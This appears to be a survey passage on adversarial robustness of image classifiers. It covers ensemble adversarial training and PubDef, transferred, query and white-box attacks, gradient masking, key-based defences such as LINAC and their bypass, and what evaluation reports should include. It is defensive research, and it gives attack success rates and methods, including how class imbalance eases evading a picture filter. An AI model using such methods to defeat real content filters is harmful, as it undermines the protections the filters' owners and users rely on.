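| Inception-v3 | Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception-v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception-v3 | Ensemble, two outside networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception-v3 | Ensemble, three outside networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
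| Inception-ResNet-v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ensemble | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

These figures include mistakes the networks make without an attack. The worst transferred attack raised Inception-ResNet-v2's error rate by 14.7 percentage points after one-step adversarial training and by 6.8 points after ensemble training.

Adding a third outside network hardly improved the protection against transfer. The paper concludes that the benefit comes mainly from making the examples on a different model from the one being trained, and that variety among the outside models adds little. But all the outside networks were ordinary convolutional ones, so the paper tested little variety.

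Ensemble training gave almost no additional protection against multi-step white-box attacks. The researchers accepted this because such attacks transferred poorly at the time. They also proved, roughly, that a network that resists the attacks used in training will have a limited error rate on a future transferred attack that is not much stronger on average.

The method did well at first. The Inception-ResNet-v2 model placed first among 70 entries in the opening round of the NIPS 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy. After the model was released, most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The entry with the best worst-case accuracy also used it, randomly altering each image before passing it to the model.

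### Stronger attacks on the same networks

Transferred attacks soon became much stronger than the ones used in training. Kurakin and colleagues describe an entry in the same competition whose makers tested their attack on two held-out ensemble-trained Inception-v3 networks. At a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time against one and 58.1% against the other. Its makers appear to have used an ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 among the networks they built the attack on, so they had a surrogate trained with the same kind of defence as the targets.

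*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works if the image shifts slightly. When computed on four ordinary networks, the attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average.

In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), an existing attack made on four ordinary surrogates fooled three ensemble-trained networks 86.6% to 91.3% of the time. The paper's own attack averaged over 98.6% across seven networks, including the four surrogates, so it must have averaged at least 96.7% on the other three even if it fooled the surrogates every time. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) also used four ordinary surrogates and reports success rates of 92.8% to 98.5% on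 adversarially trained networks.

The surrogates in these two papers included Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, the same kinds of network that had supplied examples for ensemble training, so unfamiliar surrogates don't explain why the defence failed. It more likely failed because it had been trained on one-step attacks, while the new attacks took many steps and combined several surrogates. The guarantee about future attacks didn't apply because the new attacks were much stronger than those used in training.

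### PubDef and the attacker who downloads a model

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) revived the idea with a narrower aim in *PUBDEF*. They argue that owners should use ordinary security measures where these work, such as keeping the weights secret and limiting queries, and train the model only against the attacks that remain. The easiest remaining attack is to download a public model, run a known attack on it and submit the result.

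Their attacker has full access to every public model for the task but cannot train or fine-tune a network. The attacker may submit one or more adversarial inputs but cannot make the many queries that a query attack needs. For the picture filter, this is someone who can run published code but has no training data and would lose their account after a few failed uploads. This setting is a restricted form of architecture mismatch because the attacker may download a surrogate but not train one. The researchers acknowledge in *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), an online summary of their work, that this attacker is weaker than one who can train a surrogate freely. They expect the attack to be the most common in practice because it requires the fewest resources.

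With these limits, the attacker chooses a public model and an attack method. With s models and a methods, there are s · a possible pairs. In the first version of the game, the owner trains one classifier against each pair and chooses which classifier to use. A payoff matrix lists the accuracy of every classifier against every pair. Accuracy is highest on the diagonal, where each classifier faces the pair it was trained against.

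The owner's best strategy is usually to choose among the classifiers at random. Suppose there were only two pairs, and each classifier was 95% accurate against its own pair and 55% against the other. An owner who chose each classifier half the time would average 75% whichever pair the attacker used. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the accuracy of four classifiers against four attacks, each made by running PGD on a different public CIFAR-10 model. At the equilibrium, the owner's average accuracy was 73.0%.

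In the second version, the owner can train a single classifier against all the pairs together. If x̂ᵢ is the image attacked with pair i, and πᵢ is the weight the owner gives that pair, training minimises the average of

J(x, y, θ) + Σᵢ πᵢ · J(x̂ᵢ, y, θ)

With equal weights, the single classifier was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% accurate against the four attacks. The lowest of these was more than 17 percentage points above the equilibrium of the first game. One network could learn to resist all four attacks, so the owner no longer had to guess which one to expect. There is no known efficient way to find the equilibrium of this second game, and the method, called PubDef, does not try to find it. In most cases, picking one pair at random for each training step worked as well as more complicated schemes.

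### Choosing the outside models

Training against every public model would take a lot of compute, so PubDef uses three or four. Sitawarin and colleagues found that these should differ mainly in how they were trained. They sorted public models into four groups: ordinary models, models adversarially trained in the l-infinity norm, models adversarially trained in the l2 norm, and models trained to cope with natural damage such as blur and noise. PubDef uses one model from each group. It uses only three models for ImageNet and for CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, because too few public l2 models exist for those datasets.

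The owner starts with the most robust model in each robust group and any ordinary model, then tests the defence against attacks from all the public models. If another model in a group produces a much more damaging attack than the chosen one, the owner swaps it in and retrains. CIFAR-10 needed no swaps, and the other two datasets needed one each.

The next table shows how the choice of outside models affected accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most damaging attack.

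| Outside models used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One chosen from each group | 88.6 |
| No ordinary model | 83.4 |
| No l-infinity model | 80.6 |
| No l2 model | 60.1 |
| No damage-resistant model | 56.9 |
| One picked at random from each group | 77.3 |
| Four picked at random, groups may repeat | 62.9 |

Using all 24 public models instead of four improved accuracy under attack by only about one point, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about as much. Covering all four kinds of training therefore mattered far more than the number of models. Picking models at random within each group lowered accuracy by 11 points on average.

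A classifier trained only on attacks from an l2 model was over 80% accurate against attacks from the l-infinity group, but one trained only on attacks from an l-infinity model had little protection against attacks from the l2 group. Ensemble adversarial training used only ordinary outside models, which may be another reason it generalised less well.

### Results against 264 attacks

For each dataset, Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against attacks made with 24 public models, half of them ordinary and half robust, and 11 attack methods, giving 264 pairs of model and method. They scored each defence by its percentage accuracy under the pair that lowered it most, as if the attacker knew which pair to choose. They compared PubDef with DVERGE and TRS, the two methods for training diverse ensembles, and with the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture from RobustBench,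 a public ranking of robust models.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst pair | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, worst pair | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 | 6.3 | 2.1 | – | – |
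| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 39.1 | – | – |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef was the most accurate defence on every dataset, with and without an attack. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it lost less than two points of accuracy on unaltered images, while adversarial training lost 11 and 17 points respectively. This smaller loss matters most to owners whose classifiers face few attacks, according to the calculation from Raff and colleagues.

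The ImageNet comparison probably exaggerates PubDef's lead. The 24 surrogates include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that seems to be the model PubDef is compared with. Djilani and colleagues list that model's accuracy under white-box attacks as 35.0%, close to the 36.2% in the table. If so, the adversarially trained model faced an attack computed on itself, and PubDef did not. The CIFAR-100 comparison appears to have the same flaw, but the CIFAR-10 comparison does not, so PubDef's lead of almost 20 points there is better evidence. Even on ImageNet, PubDef's accuracy under its worst attack equals the other model's accuracy with no attack, so PubDef would remain ahead in a fair test.

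Without adversarial training, the DVERGE and TRS ensembles scored only 33.4% and 30.1% on CIFAR-10. Making an ensemble's members differ from one another does not guarantee that they differ from the attacker's surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore tried a version of TRS that penalises alignment with the public models' gradients. It reached 49.9%, still far below a network trained directly on the attacks.

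### Unfamiliar surrogates and attack methods

PubDef was trained on only three or four of the 264 pairs of surrogate model and attack method, all using PGD. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% against the worst training pair and 88.6% against the worst pair whose surrogate and attack method were both new. On ImageNet, new surrogates alone lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 68.6%, while new attack methods alone lowered it to 63.0%. The surrogate mattered less than the attack method, as it did in the later attacks on ensemble-trained networks.

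The researchers had checked all the public models when choosing which to train on, so these surrogates were not completely new to the defence. The researchers also tried several training losses and reported results for good ones. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack ranged from 57.3% to 63.0% depending on the loss. Most of the surrogates had been trained on the same benchmark dataset as the target, so the tests did not vary the data much either.

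The defence may generalise because transferred attacks resemble one another. White-box attackers can use any perturbation within the budget, but attacks made on public models produce only a limited set. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity was 0.23 between perturbations made on different l-infinity models and 0.24 between those made on different l2 models. In a few sample images, about 15 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance within each of these groups. A network that resists a few such perturbations may therefore resist most of them. This similarity doesn't explain the defence's good results against ordinary surrogates, whose perturbations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04.

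Attackers can also combine public models. Sitawarin and colleagues built three combinations of four models and ran all 11 methods on each. The best of these 33 attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did less damage than the best attack on a single surrogate. The researchers did not try more elaborate combinations, such as those of up to 64 models used by Liu and colleagues.

### Attackers with more access

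PubDef gives no protection against a white-box attacker. PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%.

It also gives weak protection against query attacks unless the owner adds another defence. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under Square Attack with 1,000 queries. The last two columns show accuracy when the owner adds random noise to every input to make the classifier's answers less useful to the attacker.

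| Model | No attack | Square Attack | No attack, with noise | Square Attack, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3 | 0.2 | 89.2 | 66.2 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 67.3 | 85.0 | 78.9 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 8.8 | 88.9 | 79.8 |

With noise, PubDef was slightly more accurate than adversarial training under attack and about four points more accurate without an attack. But the noise lowered PubDef's accuracy on unaltered images by 7.2 points, which is most of its original advantage. For an owner who has to worry about queries, the benefit of PubDef is therefore much smaller than in the main results.

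Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a private surrogate, perhaps by paying people to label images or by using the target's outputs, and that this might defeat the defence. They didn't test this. The most dangerous surrogate would probably be another PubDef model. An outsider who learned that the company with the picture filter used PubDef could download the same few public models, make the same training attacks and train a similar classifier with the published code.

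This would not require unusual resources. If one pass through the data takes time T in ordinary adversarial training, N passes take NT. PubDef takes about

16T + 0.2NT

The first term is for preparing the attacks, which the owner does only once. For 50 passes, the total is 26T, about half the computation needed for adversarial training. An imitator benefits from this reduction as much as the owner does.

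Results for similar defences are mixed. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that one ensemble-trained Inception-v3 resisted examples made on another, but the tests used only attacks from 2017. DVERGE, as the previous section showed, did much worse against surrogates with the same defence. PubDef may be at greater risk than DVERGE because it has no white-box robustness to protect it if the surrogate is a close match.

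### Recent evidence

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* later tested the same kind of training on detectors of synthetic media, using attacks made with several surrogates and several methods. More varied training attacks gave more protection when the test data came from the same source as the training data. On other datasets, the benefit depended heavily on how closely they matched the training data. A company whose users upload pictures unlike its training data might therefore get less protection than the PubDef results suggest.

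There are also more robust public models now than in 2023, and *Defense That Attacks* found that these often make better surrogates than ordinary models. An owner who uses PubDef would need to check new releases and retrain if one produced a more damaging attack.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that a published defence can expose private systems that use the same method, and recommends that designers aim for different weaknesses from one another as well as for robustness. The paper did not test PubDef, but the warning seems to apply to it. If many companies trained against the same few public models, their classifiers might share weaknesses. If one company then published its classifier, attackers could use it to craft attacks on the others. PubDef's threat model includes this attack, because it allows any public model as a surrogate.

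## What a test against a mismatched attacker proves

PubDef was 88.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the worst of 264 transferred attacks and 0% accurate under a white-box attack. These results measure accuracy against different attackers, so anyone who sees only one will misjudge the defence.

A successful attack proves more than a failed one. If an adversarial example made on a surrogate fools the target, any attacker who knows more about the target could have made it too. If the attack fails, the test rules out only that attack, run on that surrogate with that budget.

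### Six tests

The table lists six tests, roughly in order of how much the attacker knows.

| Attacker in the test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One surrogate, unaware of the defence | The defence disrupts perturbations made on that model | Whether another surrogate would work |
| Several surrogates with different architectures and training | The result doesn't depend on one lucky pairing | Whether knowing the defence would help |
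| Defence-aware surrogate | Knowing the method is not enough without the trained weights or a key | Whether the target's answers give away the rest |
| Surrogate trained on the target's answers | That number of answers is too few to copy the target's weaknesses | Whether an attacker could search for one input directly |
| Query attack | The answers don't guide a search within the query limit | Whether the weights would |
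| White-box attack tailored to the defence | The best attack the testers could build fails | Attacks nobody has thought of |

Many defences that withstand a mismatched attacker fail against attackers who know more about them. The eight-model DVERGE ensemble lost about half its accuracy when the attacker's surrogate models used the same defence, and it did even worse under a white-box attack. Against a linear classifier with PCA applied to its inputs, white-box attacks succeeded about ten times as often as mismatched ones.

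An unaware attack is easy to stop because the attacker fitted it to a different function. Almost any change to the target will disrupt the perturbation, even one that leaves the target's decision boundary as close to the input as before. A test against an unaware attack therefore can't distinguish these changes from ones that make the classifier harder to fool.

### When the weaker attacker wins

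A white-box attacker can always ignore the target's weights and use a surrogate, so the best white-box attack must succeed at least as often as the best transferred one. If transferred attacks succeed more often in a test, the white-box attacks missed adversarial examples that exist. Usually this means that the target's gradients are masked, as in the one-step adversarial training described in the previous section.

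Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference whose inventors had reported white-box security without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which a defence can cause it:

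- Some step has no usable gradient, or a numerically unstable one.
- The defence is random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next.
- The input passes through many rounds of computation, so the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high white-box accuracy with low accuracy under black-box attacks as a strong sign of obfuscated gradients. If accuracy under black-box attacks is moderate, the defence probably combines some real robustness with some gradient masking. A small gap between white-box and black-box accuracy may have a simpler cause, such as a white-box attack with too few steps.

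A defence may be obfuscating its gradients even when transferred attacks do no better than direct ones, because the transferred attacks may also have failed if the surrogate was poor. Researchers often look for four other signs of obfuscation: one-step attacks succeed more often than iterated ones, attacks with an unlimited budget succeed less than 100% of the time, a larger budget does not raise the success rate, and random changes produce adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add noise inside the network and found that checking for all five signs does not detect every case.

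Masking can also arise by accident. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found it in language classifiers whose confidence scores differed greatly from their accuracy. This mismatch interfered with the attacker's search and made the models look more robust than they were.

Some defences defeat standard attacks by adding dummy classes to the network's outputs. An attack that only tries to move an input out of its correct class tends to move it into a dummy class, where it does no harm. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes an attack that takes the dummy classes into account and reports that these defences are much weaker than earlier tests suggested.

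How much a white-box test proves depends on how strong the attack is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to attack them with full knowledge of how they worked. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of test can't be automated.

### Nine defences retested

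In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues compared an unaware attacker with one who learns from the target's answers. The unaware attacker trained a small convolutional network on the target's full training data with the original labels. The second attacker, whom they call adaptive, trained a network on the target's answers using the method of Papernot and colleagues, with four rounds of new images. The number of images doubled each round, so at full strength this attacker needed hundreds of thousands of answers.

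They tested nine defences, most of them from leading conferences. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under an untargeted momentum attack. Of their six attack methods, this one did the most damage to an undefended network. Where a defence had several versions, the table lists one.

| Defence | No attack | Unaware surrogate | Surrogate trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 38.4 | 25.9 |
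| ADP (diverse ensemble) | 94.3 | 38.5 | 14.7 |
| k-winners-take-all | 87.5 | 38.5 | 13.5 |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.1 | 38.1 | 22.9 |
| Distribution classifier | 83.2 | 40.0 | 24.9 |
| ComDefend (autoencoder) | 88.5 | 36.4 | 34.3 |
| Feature distillation (JPEG) | 71.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Random transformations (BaRT-4) | 75.1 | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| The Odds are Odd (detector) | 71.4 | 61.7 | 57.8 |
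| Buffer zones (BUZz-8) | 75.7 | 89.2 | 92.6 |

Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points under any adaptive attack. ADP and k-winners-take-all appeared to neither help nor hurt accuracy under the unaware attack, but the adaptive attack left both less accurate than no defence at all. K-winners-take-all masks the gradient by using an activation function with sudden jumps. This gave no protection against an attacker who could compute gradients on a model that copied the network's behaviour.

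Buffer zones did best. This defence runs several classifiers, each behind its own secret transformation, and rejects any image on which they disagree. Its accuracy is higher under attack than without one because rejecting an attack counts as a success, while rejecting an ordinary image counts as a mistake. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that rejection also leaves the attacker with less training data, because their attacker discarded rejected images. They left open whether an attacker could learn from the rejections.

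In this comparison, the unaware test on CIFAR-10 identified the same defences as the adaptive test. Only buffer zones and The Odds are Odd gained more than 25 points in the unaware test, and the same two did so in the adaptive test. But Tramèr and colleagues broke The Odds are Odd with a white-box attack, the last test in the sequence.

The amount of training data mattered as much as access to the target. An adaptive attacker with only 1% of the data left the undefended network 79.3% accurate, doing far less damage than an unaware attacker with all the data. The six tests are therefore not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest attack, and a defence that passes a later test can still fail an earlier one.

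### Mismatched data and adversarial training

Alecci and colleagues measured how much each mismatch in their DUMB model weakens an attack when the target has no defence. They trained 72 classifiers on three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they varied the source of the pictures (Bing or Google), the architecture (AlexNet, ResNet18 or VGG11) and the share of the smaller class in the training data (20% to 50%). They tried seven computed attacks and six simple edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. This gave 12,960 tests, all on pictures that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

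The computed attacks did much worse when the architectures differed, and most barely worked. The translation-invariant attack, the only one of the seven designed to transfer, did best. The simple edits beat the computed attacks in about a quarter of comparisons, mostly when the architectures differed.

How well attacks transferred also depended on the task and the class. They transferred poorly between classifiers that told bikes from motorbikes, which made almost no mistakes, and well between classifiers that told men from women, which made many. A defence tested only on an easy dataset may therefore look better than it is. When one class made up only 20% of the target's training data, attackers could easily get its pictures misclassified as the larger class, but the reverse was very hard. This would help someone trying to evade a picture filter if forbidden pictures were the rare class.

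These results probably understate what a mismatched attacker can do today, because the newer attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark often transfer between architectures. But the budgets were large. Alecci and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the common budget of 8/255, and changes that large can damage the picture.

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, repeated the experiment with defended targets. They trained every target in ten ways, one normal and nine using some form of adversarial training, which gave 240 targets per task and 129,600 tests. All the surrogates were undefended. They describe case C1 as white-box, but when the target is defended it is close to classifier mismatch, because the surrogate matches the target's data and architecture but not its defence.

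Their measure compares an attack's success rate on the normally trained target, S₀, with its success rate on the adversarially trained one, S₁:

mitigation = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀

The strongest method recomputed the attacks on the current model throughout training and gradually enlarged them. It removed up to 96.7% of an attack's success on the easiest task, and often more than 60% when the attack was strong. But in 20.5% of all tests, adversarial training made the target easier to fool, with an average mitigation of −35.9%.

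The negative results sound worse than they are because the measure exaggerates small changes in low success rates. If an attack's success rate rises from 4% to 6%, the mitigation is −50%. Attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time without the defense accounted for 72.5% of the negative results. For attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, the negative results averaged only −2.7%.

Marchiori and colleagues also report that C4 and C8, in which both architecture and class balance differ, had the highest rates of negative results, at 32.0% and 28.7%. These figures are shares of all negative results, and each case makes up a quarter of the tests, so we should expect large shares. Grouping the cases by architecture is more informative. Pairs with different architectures made up two thirds of the tests and 81% of the negative results. If the overall rate of 20.5% applies to these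 tests, adversarial training backfired about 25% of the time when the architectures differed and about 11.5% of the time when they matched.

### Defended surrogates and the value of secrecy

Testing a robust target only with undefended surrogates can make it look much safer than it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* measured this effect with nine attacks. The table shows average error rates in per cent, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The robust surrogate is the model with median robustness among the public models collected.

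| Surrogate | Ordinary targets, CIFAR-10 | Robust targets, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary targets, ImageNet | Robust targets, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary | 77.4 | 14.8 | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| Robust | 26.8 | 21.3 | 32.4 | 32.6 |

On average, an attacker does best with a surrogate of the same kind as the target. The averages include some weak attacks, and this advantage is larger for the strongest ones. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an ordinary surrogate raised the robust targets' error rate by 4.6 percentage points, and the best with a robust surrogate raised it by 17.2. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 3.7 and 8.1. Many published benchmarks use only ordinary surrogates, so their results are close to the lower figures.

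LGV is an exception. It fooled ordinary CIFAR-10 targets more than 90% of the time even when it started from the median robust surrogate. LGV trains the surrogate further without adversarial examples, which probably removes the surrogate's robustness.

The previous section described the paper's two games about revealing that a model is robust. In the first, both sides choose at the same time, and in the second, the attacker sees the owner's choice before choosing. The second was worse for the owner in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by about one point at most. If the attacker could also pick the best attack, revealing the choice left the owner no worse off on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet.

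Even this small loss depends on the assumption that the owner must commit to one kind of model in the second game, whereas in the first the owner may choose at random. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can announce the probabilities of a random choice without losing anything, as long as the outcome stays secret. An owner could therefore announce that an ordinary model handles one input in five, and would lose security only by revealing which inputs.

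The game also covers only whether the target is robust and leaves out the effect of revealing which defence the owner uses, which can matter far more. Against input purifiers, for example, attacks that ignored the purifier mostly failed, while attacks computed through a different purifier mostly succeeded.

### A defence with a secret key

Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only a short key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) applies this assumption to a classifier. Its defence, LINAC, trains a small network on each incoming picture to predict the colour at every pixel position. LINAC then gives the classifier the values from one of the small network's hidden layers instead of the colours. A 64-bit key determines the small network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the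 pixels.

The attacker in this test knows the method, the training data and the classifier's weights, but not the key. Guessing the key did not help. The classifier was 93.1% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with the right key, but averaged about 30% across 100,000 random keys, the best of which reached 57%.

Without the key, the attacker cannot compute the defended classifier's output or gradient, so they need a surrogate. The table shows accuracy under attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. An image counts as correct only if the defended classifier still labels it correctly after each of four attack methods is run on every surrogate in the row.

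| Model used to compute the attacks | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.9 |
| Ten LINAC classifiers with other keys | 75.6 |
| Adversarially trained network (l-infinity) | 55.0 |
| Ten classifiers with a simplified LINAC | 51.2 |
| Adversarially trained network (l2) | 39.2 |
| All 23 of these surrogates | 37.0 |
| Bypass | 35.3 |

An evaluation that stopped after the first row would have reported more than twice the accuracy of one that continued to the last. The defence-aware surrogates in the second row also produced much weaker attacks than a single adversarially trained network without LINAC. A surrogate built with the wrong key copies the defence poorly, so testers can't assume that a defence-aware surrogate is always the stronger test.

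The bypass in the last row is an attack that Rusu and colleagues designed for defences with a key. The attacker keeps the classifier f, with its known weights, and trains a new network h to stand in for the secret step:

minimise over h: E[ J(f(h(x)), y) ]

This attack needs neither the key nor any outputs from the target. The combination of h and f classified 95.4% of unaltered test images correctly, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. The classifier behind LINAC is therefore no more robust than an ordinary one, and the remaining 35.3% accuracy reflects how poorly h approximates the secret step.

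The same bypass reduced the accuracy of an older defence, which shuffles blocks of pixels according to a key, to 0%. That defence had remained 69% accurate against transferred attacks from adversarially trained surrogates, with an l2 budget of 0.5.

Rusu and colleagues report upper limits on LINAC's accuracy under attack and do not claim that it is robust. The limit fell from 82% to 35% as they tried better attacks, and a closer imitation of the secret step could lower it further. They also assumed that the attacker gets no answers from the running system, but anyone who uploads pictures to a filter learns which ones get through. Their tests therefore provide little evidence of LINAC's accuracy against an attacker who trains a surrogate on those answers or uses queries to search for adversarial examples.

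### The dispute over white-box tests

Researchers disagree about whether a defence that fails a white-box test is worth anything. Those who insist on the test argue that security must not depend on secrecy. A leaked defence is harder to replace than a leaked key, because the owner has to design and train a new one. Testers also can't list every surrogate an attacker might use, so a good result against a few of them may only mean that the testers chose the wrong ones. Past results support this view. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they describe.

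Others reply that white-box attackers hardly exist and that designing for them wastes effort. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that much of the field studies attackers with no clear counterpart in real security problems. Few real attackers have to start from an input someone else chose and change it invisibly. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* argues that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most deployed systems because owners guard the model weights, and that query limits can stop most query attacks. Raff and colleagues go further and argue that most applications may have no immediate need for robust models.

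Requiring white-box security would also rule out PubDef in favour of adversarial training, which is much less accurate on ordinary images. A company whose attackers can only download public models would lose accuracy to protect against attacks it doesn't face.

Much depends on whether the owner can keep the attacker mismatched for as long as the system runs. This can fail, as it did with Gmail's file classifier, whose weights were already public. Even without any weights, an attacker who learns the defense method gains a great deal, as the purifiers and the DVERGE ensemble show.

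No result against a mismatched attacker can establish that a classifier is robust, so the white-box side has the better case when a paper claims robustness. An owner may still reasonably deploy a defence that fails the white-box test, as the other side argues, but should be able to say exactly what the attacker lacks and what would happen if it leaked. Mahmood and colleagues add that passing a white-box test is not enough either, because masked gradients can make a white-box attack fail where a simpler one succeeds.

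### What a report should include

The experiments above suggest what readers need in order to interpret a test against a mismatched attacker:

- Every surrogate, with its architecture, how its owner trained it and whether it includes the defence. The set should contain at least one ordinary and one robust model, since on CIFAR-10 the choice changed the damage to robust targets from 4.6 to 17.2 points.
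- How far the attacker's training data overlaps with the target's. The adaptive attack left an undefended network 79.3% accurate when the attacker had 1% of the data and 25.9% accurate when the attacker had all of it.
- The norm and size of the budget, with results for at least one small budget at which the pictures remain clear.
- Success rates on inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack, alongside its accuracy on all unaltered inputs. One version of the random transformations was 46.6% accurate under a Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks like serious damage until one learns that it was only 48.7% accurate without an attack. If the defence can reject inputs, the report should also say how many ordinary inputs it rejects.
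- The same attack's result on the undefended model. That Carlini-Wagner attack left the undefended network 92.3% accurate, so resisting it proves nothing.
- A worst-case score as well as an average. PubDef's evaluation used the most damaging pair of surrogate and attack, but an attacker who can try several times may do better than any one pair. If two attacks each fool a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either one and 0% if an image has to survive both.
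- Results for a defence-aware surrogate, a query attack and a tailored white-box attack, or a statement that the testers did not try them.
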